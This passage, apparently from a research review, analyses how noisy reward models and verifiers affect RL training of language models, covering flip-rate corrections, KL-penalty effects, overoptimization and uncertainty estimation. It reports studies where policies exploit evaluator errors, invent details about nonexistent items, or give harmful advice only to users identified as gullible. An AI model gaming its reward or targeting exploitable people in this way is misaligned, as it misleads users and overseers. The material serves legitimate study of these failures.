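| Share of responses that are right | Quiet region (5% flips) | Noisy region (30% flips) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The noisy region is therefore most disadvantaged on its hardest and easiest problems. Random flips also create misleading contrasts between responses. When all eight responses are wrong, a perfect verifier gives no signal, but one with a 30% false-positive rate accepts at least one 94% of the time. The resulting updates favour no particular wrong answer on average, but they add variance.

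GRPO's division by the group standard deviation matters for numerical scores too. If true rewards within a group have standard deviation τ and the evaluator adds zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ, the noise increases the denominator and reduces the signal to a fraction $\tau/\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ of its noise-free size. With τ = 1, that fraction is 0.89 for σ = 0.5 and 0.45 for σ = 2. So under GRPO, unlike REINFORCE, even zero-mean noise slows learning in the noisier region.

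### Correcting for the flips

If $a$ and $b$ are known, a simple formula makes the rewards right on average:

$$\hat r = \frac{s - a}{1 - a - b}$$

If a judge rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.75 and a rejected one gets −0.75. Right answers then average 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.

This adjustment has no effect by itself in GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undo any shift or stretch of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would have been without flips. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, does not have this problem.

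They tested the Dr. GRPO version with real reward models, converting the scores into right-or-wrong verdicts. To estimate the flip rates, they set aside 20% of the training data and made half of its correct answers wrong by changing numbers or adding bugs.

| Task | Model trained | Reward model | a | b | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 | 0.32 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
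| School mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 | 0.39 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 | 0.32 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| School mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 | 0.39 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Programming | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Programming | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

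The gains are real, but it is hard to attribute them to better information about which answers are right. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of flip rates for all prompts, so in Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number. This has much the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. It could also explain why, in a test with artificial flips, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, while the model trained without any flips reached only 65.7%.

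Correcting with a single pair of flip rates also leaves the relative gap in signal between regions unchanged. If 80% of prompts keep 0.9 of the signal and 20% keep 0.4, the average is 0.8, and dividing by it gives 1.125 and 0.5. Closing the gap would require separate flip rates for each region, which El Mansouri and colleagues leave to future work. Dividing the noisy region's rewards by 0.4 would also multiply their variance by $1/0.4^2$, or 6.25.

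*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a second correction that needs only the false-negative rate. A developer can estimate that rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second verifier, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). Estimating the rate separately for each region seems feasible, at least where the second verifier is reliable.

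### Experiments with imperfect verifiers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rate or Fate?* that random flips change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as $1-a-b$ is positive and there is no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with GRPO for 1,410 steps, five times per setting. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy.

| False positives | False negatives | Signal left (1 − a − b) | Accuracy after training |
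|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The order fits the theory, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up. The two rows with 0.3 of the signal left differ, perhaps partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. On a problem the policy solves 13% of the time, in groups of eight, the average advantage gap between right and wrong answers is about 25% larger with only false negatives than with only false positives. Above 50% accuracy, the gap would be larger with only false positives.

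*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computation closes the gap. With two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, the gap persisted even when the researchers sampled many more responses per prompt. Extra responses reduce the variance but don't restore the lost signal, which extra training steps could do, so the result is less of a contradiction than it looks.

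Larger models seem to tolerate a lot of noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and randomly reversed all the verdicts for a group, with a fresh draw each time a problem came up. Training with clean rewards raised the model's score, the average share of tests passed with a small penalty for bad formatting, from 0.49 to 0.89. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than 0.01, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 0.02, though with only 90 test problems the true losses could be larger. At 40% the score fell sharply.

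Flipping the rewards of individual responses hurt training more than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with whole-group reversals and 0.900 without noise. GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation probably contributes, because reversing a whole group leaves the standard deviation unchanged, while individual flips usually increase it on very easy and very hard problems.

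These experiments apply one flip rate to all problems. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that comes closer to uneven noise. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on competition mathematics when every reward was reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. The model evidently transferred what it learned from the other 60%. Similar transfer between regions would make the gap smaller than the two-region calculation suggests. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were wrong. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Some Qwen models improve on older mathematics tests even with random rewards, possibly because they saw the questions in pretraining, so results from them may understate the harm from noise.

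Real verifiers' error rates differ a lot between problems. Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Even if it accepted no wrong answers, it would leave 51% of the training signal on the hard problems and 99% on the easy ones. Rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science.

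In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured a verifier's errors in 24,998 training groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model. Errors on answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, so averaging eight verdicts reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Some of the correlation may reflect how hard the prompts were.

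### Where the harmless case ends

When $a + b$ exceeds 1, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, and training makes the policy worse. In the last row of Rad and colleagues' results, training removed nearly all of the model's ability. An overall error rate can hide a group of prompts where this happens. If 80% of prompts have a signal of 0.9 and 20% have −0.1, the average is 0.7, which looks fine, but the rewards on the 20% favour wrong answers.

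Random flips also describe errors poorly when the errors depend on what a response contains. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that random flips at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning on arithmetic problems. When the verifier instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the policy could learn to trigger the error.

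## What happens when the errors are fixed and training can find them?

Training can exploit a fixed error in a reward model, just as it exploited the verifier that accepted any answer containing "python". Even if such errors scatter around zero, the overrated and underrated answers don't balance out. Under a KL penalty, the best attainable policy shifts towards the answers with the noisiest scores.

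### Why the noisier region gains weight

The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective has a simple form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use in their experiments:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is the response's score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β = 0.5, overrating a response by one point multiplies its weight before rescaling by an extra $e^2$, or 7.4, and underrating it by one point multiplies its weight by $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. If half the responses in a region have each error, the average multiplier is 3.8 even though the average error is zero, because the overrated half gains far more than the underrated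 half can lose.

For Gaussian errors, the effect on a whole region takes four steps to work out:

1. Take one prompt and two kinds of response to it, such as short and long answers. The reference model gives each kind half the probability. All the responses have a true reward of zero, so each score is just the fixed error $f$.
2. A region's new weight is its old probability times the average of $e^{f/\beta}$ over its responses.
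3. If the region has many responses with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, that average is $e^{\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$.
4. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is $e^{2} = 7.39$ for a region with σ = 1 and $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ for a region with σ = 0.5. The noisier region's share rises from 50% to 7.39/(7.39 + 1.65), or 82%.

A weaker penalty makes the shift much larger:

| β | Share of responses in the noisier region | Average score | Average true reward |
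|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 | 59% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 1.73 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 3.99 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, the policy ends up 1.9 nats from the reference model, about as far as best-of-18 sampling could move it, without any useful improvement.

Letting the true rewards vary doesn't change the split. If they vary in the same way in both regions and are independent of the errors, the average multiplier is

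$$\mathbb{E}[e^{(r^*+f)/\beta}] = \mathbb{E}[e^{r^*/\beta}] \times \mathbb{E}[e^{f/\beta}]$$

The first factor is the same for both regions, so the shares are still 82% and 18%. The policy gains true reward by favouring the better responses within each region, but it gains equally in both, so moving from one region to the other adds no true reward.

The shift does harm if the noisier region's responses are also worse. Suppose they are half a point worse on average. A perfect evaluator would cut the region's share from 50% to 27%, but the noisy evaluator raises it to 62%. The shift between regions then lowers the average true reward by 0.06.

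These regions are kinds of response to the same prompt. A policy doesn't choose its prompts, so an evaluator that is noisy on every response to a Swahili prompt will make the policy drift further from the reference model on Swahili prompts, but won't make it answer more of them. At β = 0.5, the errors alone would move the policy 2 nats from the reference model on prompts where σ = 1, and 0.5 nats where σ = 0.5.

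### What the calculation assumes

Whether the errors are independent across responses matters most. If all the responses in the noisier region share a single error, the evaluator is biased there. An error of +1 would raise the region's share to 82%, and an error of −1 would cut it to 8%.

Real errors are probably somewhere in between, with similar responses sharing similar errors. This matters for training because a policy almost never writes the same long response twice, so an error tied to one exact wording affects training in much the same way as redrawn noise. An error tied to a style, such as ending with a list of resources, affects thousands of responses, so the policy can learn the pattern. The formula is therefore more realistic if we replace single responses with styles and let σ be the spread of errors between styles.

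The formula is also accurate only if there are enough styles. At β = 0.5 and σ = 1, the optimal policy's typical response in the noisier region is overrated by two standard deviations. Before training, about one response in 44 is overrated by at least that much. At β = 0.25, the typical response is overrated by four standard deviations, and only about one response in 32,000 starts out that overrated. A region with a few hundred styles probably contains nothing that overrated, so the formula would exaggerate the shift.

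The distribution of the errors also matters. If every error were exactly one standard deviation up or down, the noisier region would get 71% of the probability at β = 0.5, not 82%. If the errors followed a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviations, the noisier region's expected multiplier would be infinite. The average over its actual responses would grow with the number of responses, and the region would eventually take nearly all the probability.

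### Heavy tails defeat the penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that whether the KL penalty can limit the damage from errors like these depends on their tails. They call a distribution of scores heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(s > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

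With heavy-tailed scores, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. The trick is to behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally give a response with an enormous score. To raise the average score by about one point, for example, a policy can produce scores above some threshold $t$ with probability $1/t$. Here is the cost in KL divergence:

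| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | Cost if $P(s>t) = t^{-3}$ | Cost with Gaussian scores (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 50 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 5,000 nats |

With the heavy tail, higher thresholds require less change from the reference model, because it already produces huge scores often enough that making them a little more common takes almost no change. If the huge scores come from errors, the true reward stays at about the reference model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

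With Gaussian scores, the trick requires more KL divergence as the threshold rises. Shifting the whole distribution up by one point raises the average score by one with the least divergence, half a nat. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed distribution, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in the average score. They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

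This guarantee applies to the two-region example if the regions are equally good and their true rewards vary without an upper limit. The policy wastes some of its drift on the noisier region, but its true reward still rises.

The guarantee can fail if the size of the error depends on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true rewards follow a standard bell curve and the evaluator is exactly right, except on middling responses with true rewards between −1 and 1. There it adds unbiased Gaussian noise. Selecting for ever-higher scores then yields middling responses, just as best-of-N returns whichever answers have the noisiest scores. (The paper puts the limit of the average true reward at 0. It should be 1, since responses at the top of the middling band need the least luck.)

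To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used the models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, then checked whether higher scores became rarer as quickly as a light-tailed distribution would predict. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

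Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail of the score distribution, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by less than 0.03.

These tests suggest that heavy tails are not the usual problem, though they cover only two older models and the search could have missed better sequences. If errors were light-tailed and independent of true reward, true reward should not fall as optimization continues, yet it often does. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and true reward are not independent.

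### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the classic measurements of this decline. Human judgement is too expensive to collect throughout training, so they used a fixed reward model in place of people. They used this *gold* model to label training data for smaller reward models, and then to measure the quality of policies optimized against those smaller models. In Aouad and colleagues' summary of the results, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, a pattern called *overoptimization*.

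Training against newer evaluators produces similar curves. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on policies trained on medical questions with rewards from a rubric-based evaluator. On a separate medical test, the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used for training climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used judges to train policies to write stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which stories got more votes on Reddit. They rated policies by Elo, a score based on wins and losses, as in chess. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before choosing a story, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460.

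Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs than judges that answered at once. Yet policies trained with the quick judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of this gap. Either way, accuracy on the fixed pairs didn't predict how well a judge would work in training.

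A model can get worse during training even while it stays close to the reference model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% accuracy on held-out questions between steps 15 and 45, while its score rose. At step 45, its KL divergence from the reference model was only 0.007 nats. By the end of training, it had lost 43 percentage points on a larger test and was writing longer answers with more citations and legal jargon.

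The gold reward doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, it levelled off, which Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) attribute to the KL penalty. They trained policies with one to two billion parameters and used the average of two Skywork V2 reward models as the gold reward. By step 600, between 41% and 66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in gold reward.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward was a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct, calibrated before training. The policy's average reward never exceeded its true accuracy during training, and the gap between them didn't grow. The runs were short, however, with 25,600 samples each, about a twelfth as many as in Wang and colleagues' runs.

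More preference data delays the peak, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold reward that each could produce. It grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Their theory explains why. If true rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation τ, the gain from a policy $K$ nats away from the reference model is at most about

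$$\tau\sqrt{2\min(K,\ \ln M)}$$

(This leaves out a factor for how much of the data is relevant to a given prompt.) Drifting much beyond $\ln M$ nats therefore brings no benefit and may do harm. For 100,000 comparisons, that limit is 11.5 nats, and for 1,000 it is 6.9. If the same rule holds within each language or subject, a KL penalty that suits a language or subject with plenty of data will be too weak for one with little. Aouad and colleagues varied only the total amount of data, so this is an extrapolation.

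### Do policies move to where scores are unreliable?

An overoptimization curve shows that the score no longer tracks true quality, but it doesn't show which responses are misjudged. Some of the best evidence on that comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, that had the same overall accuracy (79.8%) but made different errors. Neither could check facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to responses with confident details, and the Llama model to responses that appeared diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up.

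They then asked the policies ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist:

| Policy | Reward model used in training | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Fake items given invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
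| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Each policy moved towards the kind of answer its own reward model overrated. The share of ordinary questions answered correctly by the Llama policy trained with the Llama reward model fell from 35% to 2%.

Sycophancy didn't increase, although neither reward model penalized it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, both models gave about the same score to responses that agreed and responses that didn't, while the gold reward was clearly lower for those that agreed. The formula for the optimal policy explains why sycophancy didn't increase. A response's weight depends on its score, not on its error, so training doesn't favor an overrated bad response over a good one that scores just as high.

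Policies can also learn which inputs have an unreliable evaluator. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), simulated users rated a therapy chatbot's replies, and the ratings became the reward. Even when only 2% of users were gullible enough to reward harmful replies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned to recognize them from the conversation and give them harmful advice. It behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly have shown the problem.

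In both experiments, though, the errors within a region consistently lean in one direction, so the results are evidence that the policy drifts towards regions where the evaluator is biased. There is little evidence that it drifts towards regions where the evaluator is noisy. None of these studies measured how widely an evaluator's errors varied in each region before training and then tracked how much the policy wrote there. The 82/18 split follows from the mathematics, but it is still only a prediction about real training.

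Two other papers give reasons to expect the drift but don't measure it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that training AI research agents on human approval would leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model is fitted to responses from an early policy, and that the fit gets worse as the policy changes. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, this happens even with unlimited data. Noise could therefore grow during training in the regions that the policy moves into.

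### Reliability at different score levels

Reliability may also vary with the score itself. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had a model write ten programs for each of 164 problems, grouped programs with similar scores, and checked how many in each group worked. Over ten repeats, the share of working programs was stable in groups with high or low scores but varied in groups with middling scores.

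They therefore changed the training procedure to leave out many of the middling responses. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses and the reward model ranks them. One version then trains only on the best and the worst. Another gives half the weight to the best and spreads the rest over all the others. To compare the filters, Zhang and colleagues calculated how well a straight line through the group averages predicted actual performance from the score ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit):

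| Policy that wrote the responses | No filter | Best only | Best and random others | Best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Midway | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| At the end | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Policy filtration raised the results of 7-billion-parameter models by 7.9% on HumanEval, 0.7% on MBPP and 10.0% on a harder set of contest problems.

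The gains support the method, but the explanation for them is less certain. Even with a perfectly calibrated evaluator, results would vary most in the middle of the score range, because the share of working programs in a small sample varies more when half the programs in the group work than when nearly all or nearly none do. $R^2$ also tends to rise when scores are more spread out, and keeping only the extreme scores increases their spread. So the table doesn't prove that the evaluator's errors are larger on middling responses.

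It also doesn't show that high scores stay reliable under stronger selection. The fit was about as good at the end of training as at the start, which is reassuring. But it was poor for the best responses alone, so the scores were much less useful for telling which of several high-scoring responses was better.

### An accurate evaluator can still train a policy slowly

Training on the best and worst responses also increases the differences between their scores, which may help even if the evaluator is equally reliable on all responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of these differences, measured as the variance of the scores among one policy's own responses to a prompt. The paper calls this reward variance, but this report uses *reward spread* to avoid confusion with noise.

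The policy in the earlier example gives right and wrong answers equally often and has one adjustable weight. If an evaluator scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, the gradient is 0.25. If another evaluator scores them 0.55 and 0.45, the gradient is 0.025. Both evaluators rank every pair correctly, but training with the second is ten times slower at first.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

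$$(\text{reward spread})^{-1/3}$$

This is a lower limit, so the real slowdown can be worse. It also means a perfectly accurate evaluator can improve a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. Because the spread depends on which responses the policy tends to write, an evaluator that works well for one policy can work badly for another.

They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its labels, and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. Here are two of the five, along with the squeezed version and ArmoRM itself, all normalized to the same overall scale:

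| Evaluator | Reward spread | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% |

Training with the squeezed evaluator raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM did. Across the evaluators, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward spread and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation means little because there were only a handful of evaluators, and one was made to be accurate and slow. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

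Errors add to the spread of rewards, so a large spread isn't necessarily good. If true rewards within a prompt have a variance of 1, independent errors with standard deviation σ raise the variance of the evaluator's scores to 1.25 when σ = 0.5 and to 5 when σ = 2. The noisier evaluator's scores will rise faster in training, but only because of its errors. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the largest spread for every policy and the biggest rise in its own score, but because its accuracy was low, it didn't produce the biggest rise in true reward.

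Learning could also be slower in languages where evaluators compress their scores into a narrow range, even if they rank every pair correctly. GRPO would undo the compression by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores, but this also gives fixed errors more influence when the responses are equally good. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong in 57% of the training groups. Any score differences in those groups came from the judge's errors, and dividing by a small standard deviation can make the advantages from tiny errors as large as those from real differences in quality.

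## How can an evaluator's noise on a given input be estimated?

Banerjee and colleagues used ten reward models to score one short answer that correctly names the two creators of Superman. The models had the same training data and settings and differed only through chance in training, yet their scores varied widely. The spread of the scores therefore gives an idea of how noisy any one of the models is on that answer. Calculating it requires no human labels, so a developer can repeat it for any input.

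Other methods estimate other kinds of noise:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Source of noise it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Scores from several retrained models or output layers | Their standard deviation | Limited data and chance in training |
| Laplace approximation | One trained model and its training comparisons | A range of scores from plausible weights | Limited data |
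| Dropout | Scores from one model with random parts switched off | Their standard deviation | Limited data, roughly |
| Mean-and-variance reward model | One response | An average reward and a σ | Inconsistent labels |
| Repeated judging | Several runs of one judge | Their standard deviation | Redrawn noise |
| Judge asked for an interval or probability | One prompt | A range or a percentage | Expected disagreement between people |

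The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) uses the standard terms for this division. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the human data, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model having learned too little.

### Disagreement between retrained models

An *ensemble* is a set of models that score the same response. Training ten complete networks takes a lot of compute, so Banerjee and colleagues used ten output layers, each with 2,048 weights, on one frozen network.

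A variance estimated from ten scores is imprecise. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution with a variance of 5, the measured variance would fall between 1.5 and 10.6 for 95% of responses. Some of the spread Banerjee and colleagues found, from 3 to 14, may therefore come from having only ten models rather than from real differences between responses.

The models can also disagree harmlessly, because Bradley-Terry training is unaffected by a constant added to all of a model's scores, so each model can end up with a different zero point. These offsets add the same amount to every variance, which makes the noise look more even than it is. If the real variances in two regions are 1 and 4, offsets with a variance of 3 turn them into 4 and 7. *RewardUQ* addresses this by adding a training term that pulls each model's scores towards zero. Another solution is to take the difference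 between two responses' scores, which cancels the offsets, and measure how much it varies across models.

Errors that all the models share are a more serious problem. The fixed error of model $k$ has two parts:

$$f_k(x,y) = c(x,y) + d_k(x,y)$$

Here $c$ is the error shared by every member of the ensemble, and $d_k$ is the error specific to member $k$. The ensemble's spread estimates only the size of $d_k$. If $c$ has a standard deviation of 1.5 and $d_k$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, each model's error has a standard deviation of 1.58, but the ensemble's spread is only 0.5. Averaging the members removes most of the $d_k$ error but leaves $c$ unchanged.

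Ensemble members share errors because they learn from the same comparisons, which reflect any odd habits of the annotators. Sharing a base model causes further shared errors. If the frozen network represents a correct answer and a confident wrong one in almost the same way, no output layer on top of it can tell them apart, and all ten members will agree on the wrong judgment.

*Helping or Herding?* found that reward model ensembles generalized better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. Both kinds beat single reward models. But even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared errors, and policies trained on these ensembles still exploited some of those errors.

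The ten layers also seem to have shared errors. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) report that the ensemble was right on 96% of ordinary chat pairs but only 44.5% of hard ones. Independent noise would leave accuracy at 50% or higher, so the layers probably made the same mistake on many of the hard pairs.

### Uncertainty about one model's weights

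The *Laplace approximation* needs only one trained model. Normal training returns the single set of weights that fits the comparisons best, but slightly different weights might fit almost as well. The method works out how much the score of a response would change across those alternatives:

1. Train the reward model and keep the best weights, $\hat\theta$.
2. Measure how sharply the fit gets worse as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$. This curvature is a matrix, $H$.
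3. Treat the true weights as bell-shaped around $\hat\theta$, with covariance $H^{-1}$.
4. Calculate the resulting standard deviation of the score.

If only the output layer is uncertain, and the frozen network turns a response into a list of numbers $z$ (its *embedding*), the version in *RewardUQ* is

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

The sum runs over the training comparisons, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. The estimate is large for responses that differ in ways the training pairs rarely did. Suppose quality in English depends on one direction in the embedding and quality in Swahili depends on another, unrelated direction. The training data has 10,000 English comparisons and 100 Swahili comparisons, and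 the two responses in each differ by one unit along the direction for their language. Then $u$ for a response one unit along the direction for its language is about 0.01 in English and 0.1 in Swahili.

The annotators' choices have no effect on $u$. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses only changes the sign of $z^+ - z^-$, and multiplying the difference by itself removes the sign. The estimate would be the same if the annotators had all chosen at random, so it measures how much data there is, not how consistent the data are. It also can't detect when the network represents a Swahili essay badly but in a way that resembles familiar English text.

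*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the approximation to a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights spread through the network. The estimate can then include uncertainty about both how the network should represent a response and how the last layer should score it.

*Dropout* is simpler. The developer switches off a random few percent of the network's final embedding, scores the response, and repeats this with new random choices. The standard deviation of the scores is the noise estimate. Its size depends partly on how much the developer switches off, so it is more useful for ranking responses by noise than for measuring how large the noise is.

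### Reward models that output a mean and a variance

A reward model can also output both an average reward $\mu$ and a noise level $\sigma$. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, URM, which learns from scores that annotators gave to single responses. If similar responses got ratings of 2, 3 and 4, the best-fitting distribution has a mean of 3 and a $\sigma$ of 0.8. The extra output doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. URM scored 92.9 on the original RewardBench, compared with 92.5 for the Skywork reward model it started from.

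The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, or PURM, learns a σ from ordinary comparisons. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, assume that each response's reward is a bell-shaped draw. The gap between two rewards is then bell-shaped too, and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over all possible gaps $z$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \int \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(z \,\middle|\, \mu_1-\mu_2,\; \sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}\right) dz$$

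Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. The integral has no closed form, so training estimates it by sampling gaps and averaging the results. It then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the choices people made.

This training raises σ on pairs that the model ranks wrongly and lowers it on pairs that it ranks correctly:

| Average gap in favour of the response people chose | Predicted chance of that choice, no noise | With noise of 2 in the gap |
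|---|---|---|
| +2 (ranked correctly) | 88% | 78% |
| −2 (ranked wrongly) | 12% | 22% |

This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens at both ends. At a gap of +2 it is flattening towards 100%, so a draw above the mean raises the probability less than an equally distant draw below the mean lowers it. At −2 it is flattening towards 0%, and the reverse is true. Moving the means would usually improve the fit further, so a large σ should persist mainly where the model can't fit all the labels by adjusting the means. A new response has no label, so its σ is only a prediction from similar responses in training.

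Sun and colleagues don't use σ directly as their measure of uncertainty. They use the overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses:

$$\text{overlap} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{S}}\; e^{-D^2/(4S)}$$

Here $D$ is the gap between the two means and $S$ is the sum of the two variances. Sun and colleagues argue that a large σ matters little when the mean is far from everything else. But by this measure, a noisier response can count as much more certain. Suppose that the other responses all have a mean of 0 and a σ of 1. A typical response has an overlap of 1 with them, while a response with a mean of 6 and a σ of 2 has an overlap of only 0.15. Yet the optimizer's curse is worst when a very high score comes with a lot of noise.

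### What a 60/40 split can mean

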